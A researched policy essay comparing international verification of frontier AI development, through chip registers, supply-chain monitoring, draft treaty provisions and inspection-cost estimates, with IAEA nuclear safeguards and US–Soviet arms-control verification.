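# Is AI development easier or harder to monitor than a nuclear weapons programme?

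## What each kind of monitoring has to count

Nuclear monitoring means checking that states use nuclear technology only in the ways they have agreed to. Its main institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants around the world. Nothing comparable exists for artificial intelligence. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems. Any government weighing such a draft would want to know whether it would find out if another party cheated, as arms-control negotiators always have.

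Both kinds of monitoring depend on something physical that violators need and inspectors can count. For nuclear weapons this is fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. For AI, under most proposals, it is AI chips, which are processors designed for AI calculations, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres. An inspector who knows where all the plutonium is can almost tell whether anyone is building a plutonium bomb, but knowing where all the chips are reveals less about whether anyone is developing AI that breaks the rules.

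### From uranium ore to a weapon

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Mills concentrate the mined ore into a powder called yellowcake, a conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, and an enrichment plant, usually a hall of fast-spinning centrifuges, separates the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce all of these grades, and enriching uranium from 0.7 to 5 percent takes more separation work than enriching it from 5 to 90 percent.

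Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically.

A bomb programme has to take one of these two routes. The other parts of a weapon, such as conventional explosives and electronics, use materials and skills common to many industries. Fissile material has few other uses and no substitute, and making it takes specialised plants that few states have. So inspectors count the material. The IAEA measures it in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment.

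The IAEA counts nuclear material through a system called safeguards. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration with their own measurements, backed by seals and cameras. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), safeguards under the standard comprehensive agreement do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Safeguards end when the material has been consumed, diluted beyond use or become impracticable to recover.

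Between those two points the basic check is the material balance, which is ordinary bookkeeping:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

Here PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that a physical count finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. Its books should show 410 kg at the end of the year. If the count finds 407 kg, the MUF is 3 kg, and inspectors cannot tell from that figure alone whether somebody took the 3 kg or it is stuck in the pipes. A measurement error of 1 percent on the 800 kg of receipts would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, so nobody expects a MUF of exactly zero in a plant that handles material in bulk. Inspectors judge whether measurement error can explain the gap, and they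 use cameras and seals to watch the ways out between counts.

The balance covers only the material a state has declared. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration (whether everything listed is as described) and its completeness (whether anything is missing). Its early safeguards mainly checked correctness. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activity in some states that already had comprehensive agreements, the agency drew up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the Protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors wider access so that they can look for anything it left out.

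Safeguards coverage is wide but uneven. The IAEA reported to its 2025 General Conference that 191 states had some form of safeguards agreement in force. In June 2026, Japan's mission in Vienna told the IAEA's Board of Governors that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and that without a Protocol the agency cannot credibly assure anyone that a state has no undeclared activity. Even with a Protocol, that assurance takes years of work. The agency's strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. According to an EU statement to the same Board, the IAEA has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities.

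### Two kinds of nuclear verification

All of this monitoring is meant to ensure that civilian material stays civilian, which is a different job from arms control. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written for people who work on AI verification, the nuclear policy specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI writers switch freely between the two. They distinguish them as verification within a state and verification between states. In the first, an international agency checks whether a state has diverted significant quantities of material from its power programme. In the second, the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping to its limits, for instance on missile numbers or nuclear tests.

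Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union at first checked some of their arms limits with satellites, and presumably spies. Arms controllers call these methods national technical means, because a state uses its own instruments and doesn't need the other side's cooperation. Later treaties added detailed declarations and on-site inspections, in which inspectors mostly did simple measuring and counting, such as counting launchers. To detect nuclear tests, a network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for the sound waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces. None of this monitoring involves drawing up a material balance.

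The IAEA's full system applies to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have only voluntary agreements, under which the agency safeguards facilities it selects from those they offer. So the two countries whose AI industries matter most to any agreement have never accepted the nationwide accounting that AI proposals tend to borrow from the IAEA. They do have experience, the United States far more than China, of monitoring in which each side keeps its weapons and most of its secrets but lets the other look at an agreed portion. An AI agreement might need elements of both systems, with an agency checking companies' data centres and rival governments checking each other.

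### What an AI chip does, and how to measure it

Developers use AI chips for training and inference, and the same chip can do either. In training, the chips run a model over enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of its internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. "Compute" means the total amount of this work, and often also the hardware that does it. The most common reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, lists the H100's speed in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* as 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic now common in AI.

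AI chips differ so much in speed that a raw count means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses speeds on paper, which can differ from real performance. Epoch's sales figures are also uncertain, and the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. These figures are much less precise than a plutonium account in kilograms, but Epoch is an outside group working from earnings reports, and an inspectorate with access to factory records would not have that disadvantage.

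An agreement would also need a compute threshold above which its rules apply, the equivalent of the significant quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four set a ceiling on the total compute of a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Some also limit the speed of a group of chips, in FLOP per second.

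The difference between total compute and computing speed matters for monitoring. Suppose the limit is a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 running at its rated speed would take about five billion seconds to reach it, and ten thousand would take about six days. Chips normally run below their rated speed. At a third of it, ten thousand H100s would need between two and three weeks, and a thousand would need about six months. A count of chips therefore shows how fast someone could reach the limit, but monitors would also need to know how long the chips ran, and on what, to tell whether anyone had crossed it.

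### From chip design to data centre

The four largest American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all leave manufacturing to other companies. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, puts Nvidia's share of all AI chip compute at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon holding most of the remainder.

The next step is to print the design onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and ASML of the Netherlands makes all of them. TSMC of Taiwan uses the machines to fabricate logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication.

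A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also carries out the last major step, advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot connect them densely enough. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC for this step at comparable scale or yield. TSMC fabricates the dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. Assemblers then build the chips into servers and data-centre operators install the servers in racks, which can take further weeks or months.

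AI chips are easier to count at the packaging stage than in the logic factories, because most of what the logic factories produce has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic output in 2025, with the rest going into phones, PCs, network equipment and other products. The same four took over 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory and the CoWoS packaging. (Epoch's introduction to its components data puts their packaging share lower, at 80 to 85 percent, after TSMC's expansion during 2025.) An inspector at the packaging line would see about 600,000 wafers a year, nearly all of them relevant, while an inspector in the logic factories would have to check more than three million. Starting at packaging is a little like starting nuclear safeguards at purified uranium and leaving out the mine. The comparison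 is imperfect, because a factory that hid logic dies before packaging would have hidden something valuable, so a careful system would probably collect records from both places.

The components data also contain a gap that resembles material unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* subtracts what the four designers used from the estimated world supply and calls the remainder "Other". That remainder combines purchases by designers Epoch does not track, such as Huawei, with idle capacity, stockpiles and modelling error, so its size does not reveal its cause, as in the plutonium plant. In the last quarter of 2024 it was about 38 percent of all high-bandwidth memory, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls.

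Chips are also concentrated among the buyers at the end of the chain. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* ("hyperscaler" is the industry term for the biggest data centre operators). Using Epoch's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of 20.2 million units trace to a named company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknowns. They call the units "chips", but their total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

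A monitor would want to know where AI chips are and who uses them, as well as who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not record the country where the chips are, and its figures for China leave out smuggled ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, so the ownership data attribute it to those companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately. Its central figures for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, a total of a little over 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total then in operation at around 16 million, on the assumption that chips go into service about three months after sale. On these estimates,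 the five leading American developers were using well under half of the world's AI compute. An agreement aimed at them would still have to cover the rest, since any sufficiently large block of it could do the same work.

### The three tasks of a chip-based regime

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to be used to violate an agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from this principle.

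One task is to keep new chips inside the system. The monitoring body would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre, and the parties would normally refuse to transfer chips anywhere else. Smuggling is the obvious way for this to fail. The task matters a lot because most of the world's capacity is so new. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch estimates it has since 2022, then about 90 percent of all the capacity ever sold dates from the most recent two years (1 − 1/3.3² ≈ 0.91). If that growth continues, a body that tracked only new chips would have records of most of the world's capacity within two years of starting.

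Another task is to find the chips that are already outside the monitoring system. States would declare most existing chips when they join, so the search is for whatever they leave out. The first two tasks are linked because the search can end early in the agreement if no new chips escape, but has to continue for as long as they do.

The last is to check what the chips inside the system are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten imagine all AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show whether the work matches what the operator declared. If doubt remains, the operator switches the hardware off and the inspectors verify that it stays off.

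Two of these tasks closely resemble nuclear ones. Tracking new chips is like recording purified uranium when it first enters the accounts, and searching for hidden chips raises the same problem of completeness that the Additional Protocol addresses. Checking how chips are used is more loosely similar to checking for what the IAEA calls misuse. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, lets it turn into plutonium and takes it out again. That violation produces plutonium, which inspectors know how to look for. But a month of forbidden training leaves a chip physically unchanged and produces a computer file, so inspectors would have to watch the training as it ran or reconstruct it from records they had reason to trust.

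Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer gaming GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis. They say further research is needed on whether such hardware could produce a violation. Their approach depends on the assumption that the dangerous work needs the specialised chips.

### What a count of chips leaves out

A regime of this kind monitors computing. The other main inputs to AI research are data, algorithms (the methods developers use to train and run models) and the people who invent them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends compute as a point of control partly because chips are physical and countable, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. This is a good reason to count chips, but the inputs that nobody can count still matter. Even a perfect chip register would not show that a researcher had found a way to train the same model with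 a tenth of the computing, and the researcher could email the method to another country.

Most compute thresholds are written around large training runs, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. It finds the same pattern at other AI laboratories. Some of the research outside final training runs may need few chips at a time.

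The IAEA can leave its figure of 8 kg of plutonium unchanged for decades because a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did fifty years ago. AI has no comparable constant. As algorithms improve, a given level of capability takes less compute, so a threshold that caught every dangerous training run in one year could miss some a few years later. The monitoring body would have to keep lowering the threshold and counting smaller and smaller groups of chips.

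## The case that AI is easier to monitor, or no harder

People who expect AI monitoring to work mostly accept that counting chips would miss some things, but they think it would still catch the projects that matter. Some argue that because so few companies can make AI chips, production would be fairly easy to watch and hard to copy in secret. Baker makes the more cautious claim that, after substantial preparation, an AI agreement could face no difficulty worse than those nuclear arms control has already handled.

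### The argument from a narrow supply chain

The bolder claim is that the chip supply chain "would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". It comes from the notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction. The treaty would forbid anyone to build it. The notes base the claim on bottlenecks in chip production, such as ASML's monopoly on EUV machines and the fact that only two or three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

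Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, repeat the passage almost word for word. They add that they don't want to overstate the point, because China's own emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, so this is a later version of the same argument and not independent support for it.

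In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, the defence analyst Scharre (2024) comes closer than either set of drafters to claiming outright that chips are easier to monitor than fissile material. Governments restricted access to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and today 32 countries run nuclear power plants while nine have nuclear weapons. He thinks governments could restrict advanced chips in the same way, and that only a handful of countries would have to agree, since the chips came from Taiwan and depended on American, Japanese and Dutch technology. His figures show that nuclear weapons spread less than nuclear power did, but not how much of that was due to monitoring.

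Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence makes a more direct comparison in its summary of a 19-author report on computing power. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls a list of industrial products with both civilian and nuclear uses. Each product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This slightly overstates the difference, because it compares the most concentrated steps in chipmaking with a list of general equipment. An enrichment plant would be a closer match for the chipmaker TSMC, and few states have one.

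The argument as a whole has four premises:

- Only a few factories can make AI chips.
- Chips are separate objects, so inspectors can count them.
- Large groups of chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.
- Nobody can do the forbidden work without a large group of chips.

There is good evidence that advanced AI chips can be counted. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide can produce them, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. An inspector with a list of those numbers would have an easier job than one drawing up a plutonium balance, because each chip is either in its rack or missing.

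AI chips are also a tiny part of the chip industry, so controls on them would not affect most of it. According to the Leverhulme Centre's summary, data-centre AI chips made up under 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI.

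The argument that electricity use makes AI development easier to monitor is strong for the biggest sites and weakens steadily for smaller ones. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw 70 megawatts before any cooling. Supplying that much power takes substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. But sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which nobody would notice from orbit.

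### How the draft agreement would keep track of chips

Scher and colleagues turn the argument into a full draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. An earlier version on the book's website, in *Article VII*, gave the on-site verification of chip use to an international agency. In the later paper, member states do the monitoring themselves and a Coalition Technical Body coordinates them, with special provision for the American and Chinese governments to check each other independently. The design has moved from something like the IAEA towards something like Soviet-American arms control. It is still a sketch, and in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the website version's drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

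The draft's central term is the "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed this limit by accident. A cluster that small would need about two years to complete a training run of the size the draft prohibits.

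Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would find its clusters, move them into such facilities where necessary, and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. The state would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they were. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the hardware to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

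Each government would round up the chips on its own territory, since it can compel companies to report, demand sales records and send the police. Other governments would check its work with satellites, spot checks on sales records, interviews and their own intelligence. The drafters would start with the largest sites. They expect to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. They don't expect to register the smallest clusters, of 16, until the second year, which seems to conflict with the 120 days the agreement allows. They also admit that a state could deliberately undermine its own round-up, in which case they would rely on intelligence and challenge inspections (inspections of a suspected site at another state's request).

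The technical body would coordinate monitoring of new chips from the production of memory and logic dies through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. If it could not monitor a factory adequately, that factory would have to stop making AI chips, which would give a government that wanted to keep its chip industry a reason to let inspectors in. Member states could normally sell one another chips, but selling chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a state that joined, built up a chip industry and then left could go on producing chips for much longer. The council could also cap the world's total output to prevent any state from building up a surplus before withdrawing.

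They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It allowed inspectors to stand at the gates of a former missile plant and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. They concede that chips are a harder case, because a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do. A chip is also much smaller than a missile, so inspectors at the gates would have to check nearly everything that left.

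Finally, the draft requires continuous verification of how owners use their chips at the declared sites. The technical body could use inspectors, cameras and power measurements, as Koopmanschap and Barten also envisage, but it could also repeat declared computations to see whether the results match, and restrict the connections between chips. Training, as developers did it in 2025, needs chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables would let a company run a finished model but not train a new one at scale. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though the drafters fear that other parties might consider this exception unfair.

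The nuclear parallel is weakest for this last part. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes, but training an AI model leaves the chips it runs on unchanged.

### What the argument needs to be true

The concentration of the industry makes it easier to monitor chips that have yet to be made, but helps much less with chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips will matter even if they soon become a small share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of a very large stock can still be a lot. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They calculate that 10,000 H100s in one place could complete a prohibited training run in little more than a day.

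The argument also depends on chip production staying concentrated. If a country can make good AI chips with its own machines and memory, monitoring TSMC and ASML will not reveal how many chips it has. The rule about stopping unmonitored factories would bind only states that had signed up to it and whose factories the other states knew about.

The argument depends most on the premise that dangerous AI development requires large groups of chips. If a developer could do dangerous work on a few dozen chips, or on gaming hardware, inspectors could keep a complete register of data centres and still miss it. The equivalent premise for nuclear weapons is a matter of physics, because a bomb requires fissile material. The premise about chips depends on the current state of research, and the drafters accept that further research would eventually make it false.

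The drafters would have member states control or ban research on much more efficient training methods, training spread across many unmonitored sites, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Each restriction protects an assumption that the monitoring system depends on. To enforce these restrictions, governments would have to monitor people as well as hardware. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That may be workable, but it is a different task from counting hardware, and the narrow chip supply chain doesn't make it easier. The argument for easy monitoring therefore applies only to hardware, and ideas would need a separate system that is less developed.

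The drafters also assume that running existing models, known as inference, is fairly harmless. In August 2025 they judged that the AI systems of the time did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. They warn that once a model can substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive monitoring. The models they assessed are now more than a year old, and the drafters expected verification to get harder the longer governments waited.

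### Baker's three comparisons

Baker wrote his 2023 study mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He calls a difficulty "manageable" if states adopted at least one nuclear verification system despite a similar or worse difficulty, and that system worked. Based on past negotiations, he identifies three kinds of difficulty that an AI agreement would probably face: secrecy and security, direct costs, and a lack of precedents and legal powers.

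Governments and companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are or let foreign inspectors near the machines. Baker replies that nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow have told each other where their nuclear weapon bases are. States have also let inspectors and cameras close to sensitive equipment, with precautions. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The comparison holds only if engineers can, like that cover, protect secrets during an inspection by finding a way to check what a chip has computed without exposing the owner's data or software. Baker lists this among the preparations that are still incomplete.

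Baker expects the direct costs of inspections to be about the same as the IAEA's or lower. Building verification features into chips would add manufacturing costs, and using them might slow the chips down. He doesn't estimate either effect, and says only that research could in theory bring both down far enough.

On precedents and legal powers, Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete monitoring system for AI, with flexible powers that governments could tighten later. IAEA safeguards grew in a similar way. They first covered only research and experimental reactors, then expanded over the 1960s to all the nuclear facilities that a state declared, and the Additional Protocol followed in the 1990s. An IAEA history notes that governments would at first have regarded short-notice inspections, now routine, as an inadmissible violation of sovereignty. The United States and the Soviet Union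 likewise tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones. Flexibility matters because the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, but needed every state to ratify the Additional Protocol separately, which took years longer.

Baker also sketches how inspectors could account for chips using methods borrowed from nuclear verification. A factory might under-report its output, hide extra machines or operate entirely in secret. An owner might remove chips from a data centre, a lorry or a plant that destroys old hardware. Baker proposes at least two checks against each of these. For example, inspectors could put meters on chip-making machines, or pick serial numbers at random and require the operator to produce those chips. Other checks are meant to find secret sites. He counts at least five layers of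 defence against hidden chips and three against tampering with known ones, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. The layers are less reassuring if a government is cheating, because it may control the factory, the roads and the data centre and could defeat several layers together.

### Estimating the cost of inspections

Baker compares the cost of inspecting chips with the cost of IAEA inspections in three ways, and calls the results back-of-the-envelope calculations.

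Baker first compares the number of AI sites with the number of inspections the IAEA already carries out. The agency made 2,900 field inspections in both 2019 and 2020. Estimates available to Baker put the number of large data centres between 100 and 1,000, with fewer still holding advanced AI chips. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern chip factories. The same number of inspections would allow two or three visits a year to each data centre, even if there were 1,000. The data-centre estimate probably needs raising after the past three years of building, but that many inspections could cover somewhat more sites, and Baker suggests that governments could limit the number of licensed AI sites if it grew too large.

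The next estimate concerns how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose there are *N* chips on the register, and a violation would need *M* of them. An inspector who picks one at random has a chance of 1 − *M/N* of missing the violation. After *n* independent picks the chance of having missed it every time is (1 − *M/N*)ⁿ. For a probability *p* of catching it at least once, in each of *F* rounds a year, the inspectors need

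$$n = F \times \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-M/N)}$$

With one round a year and a 90 percent chance of detection, this is very close to 2.3 × *N/M*. The workload therefore depends on the ratio of the world's stock to the smallest violation that matters.

Baker assumed 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far more than existed, and a violation that would use 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. With these assumptions, the formula gives 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. The IAEA was checking 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimates that it examined another 140,000 items in its physical inventories (250 items at each of 560 facilities). The upper figure for chips is about three and a half times the IAEA's total of 165,000.

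Actual stocks are much smaller than he assumed. Epoch AI's ownership data cover about 20 million H100-equivalents. If each is treated as one chip, the workload falls by a factor of 125:

| Chips needed for a violation | Examinations a year, Baker's 2.5 billion chips | Examinations a year, 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | 46,000 |
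| 100 | 58 million | 460,000 |

On current figures, Baker's conclusion looks better supported than when he wrote it, as long as a violation needs thousands of chips. He based that assumption partly on PaLM, a Google language model trained on about 6,000 chips over two months, equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year. The lower rows matter because others have proposed much stricter limits than he had in mind. Under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, a hundred H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about four months. Even with today's stock, catching the removal of a hundred chips would take nearly three times the IAEA's 165,000 examinations.

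Both numbers are also changing in ways that make monitoring harder. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach Baker's 2.5 billion in about four years. If the computing needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the workload would grow about tenfold a year, from 4,600 examinations to more than the IAEA's total within two years. An agreement that capped chip production and restricted research would slow both trends, so the ease of counting again depends on controls that are largely unrelated to it.

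Baker's last estimate is of production lost to inspections. Nuclear electricity sales make up about 0.4 percent of the world economy, so if each plant loses two days a year, the loss is around 0.002 percent of world output. For chips, he makes the extreme assumption that they account for the entire world economy. He also assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. To detect a violation involving 10,000 chips, inspectors would examine about 0.023 percent of the stock each year, and the loss would be 0.023 × 100/365, or roughly 0.006 percent of world output. This is three times the nuclear figure, but the assumption about chips' share of the economy greatly exaggerates the loss. He warns that costs could be much higher if inspectors had to interrupt production at chip factories.

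### The conditions on Baker's conclusion

These estimates cover only random checks on chips that a state has registered. They leave out the search for unregistered chips, for which Baker would use satellites, procurement records and challenge inspections. They also depend on each chip keeping a trustworthy record of its own work, such as a log that reveals tampering. Scher and colleagues assume that no such chips exist yet, so the agreement they propose needs a permanent presence at every declared site. That would cost more than occasional visits, so Baker's estimate does not apply to it.

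Experts disagree about whether engineers can build such mechanisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in 2025 that estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" for a version that rival states could rely on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verification in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort, if operators install specialised monitoring hardware and rival states share a data centre that they have both checked. The notes to *Article V* of the book's treaty adopt a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chip mechanisms that would work against a state cheating covertly, and report no known significant progress since then.

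Baker also limits his claim to AI trained on industrial quantities of specialised chips. He assumes, without arguing for it, that ordinary commercial chips would not offer a way round the rules. The rest of his argument depends on this assumption, as does that of Scher and colleagues. If it were false, Baker's inspectors would have to visit offices and homes as well as data centres.

Even within that scope, his method has another weakness, because the examples he uses to show that each difficulty was manageable come from different nuclear systems. Washington and Moscow opened missile bases to each other, while the nationwide accounts came from states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing might require both kinds of openness at once, which no nuclear agreement has required of two rival powers.

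## The case that AI is harder to monitor

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three of America's leading AI companies, called for a slower AI race in September 2026. *The Economist* wrote that enforcing limits on the training of the most powerful systems "might prove harder than monitoring stockpiles of nuclear weapons". The article also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*.

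Some of *The Economist*'s reasons are technical. A 2025 paper proposed that manufacturers sell every AI training chip with a second system attached to monitor how the owner used it. *The Economist* objected that this would take time to set up and would then create an incentive to cheat. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), in a Chinese-language summary of the article, describes this as an incentive to hide chip production. The magazine's other reasons are political. The United States and China mistrust each other, American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and President Trump had just said that slowing down would benefit only China.

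The sentence compares enforcing one agreement with monitoring another. Enforcement is the bigger job because it includes dealing with whoever breaks the rules. The claim is also bold, since governments have never fully monitored nuclear stockpiles. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") points out that under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia opened only selected parts of their arsenals to each other. Other nuclear-armed states allow no such inspections.

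### Observing, defining and agreeing

People who call AI harder to monitor may mean that a violation is harder to observe, that it is harder to define in a treaty, or that governments are less likely to agree on limits and inspections. Only the first is about monitoring in the strict sense, but the treaty's definitions and the limits and inspections governments agree to determine what inspectors look for and where they may go.

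The nuclear test ban of 1963 shows that an activity can be easy to define but hard to monitor. Everyone knew what a nuclear explosion was, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could settle doubtful cases but also gave the visitors a chance to spy, so the number of visits depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They didn't agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

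Much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons does not separate the difficulty of monitoring from the difficulty of reaching agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Recurring differences include AI's basis in software, the speed of its progress, the dominance of private companies and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. AI's basis in software mainly makes monitoring harder, while the lack of a shared view makes agreement harder but would not prevent an inspector from making a count.

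Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, finds that scholars use the nuclear analogy for more than copying institutions. Some borrow concepts, as in a strategy paper that adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this arrangement, rivals deter each other from racing to superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Others take warnings from the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Still others cite such plans to show that serious people once considered very ambitious controls. None of these uses requires chips to be as easy to monitor as uranium, so showing that they are harder to monitor would leave much of this literature unaffected.

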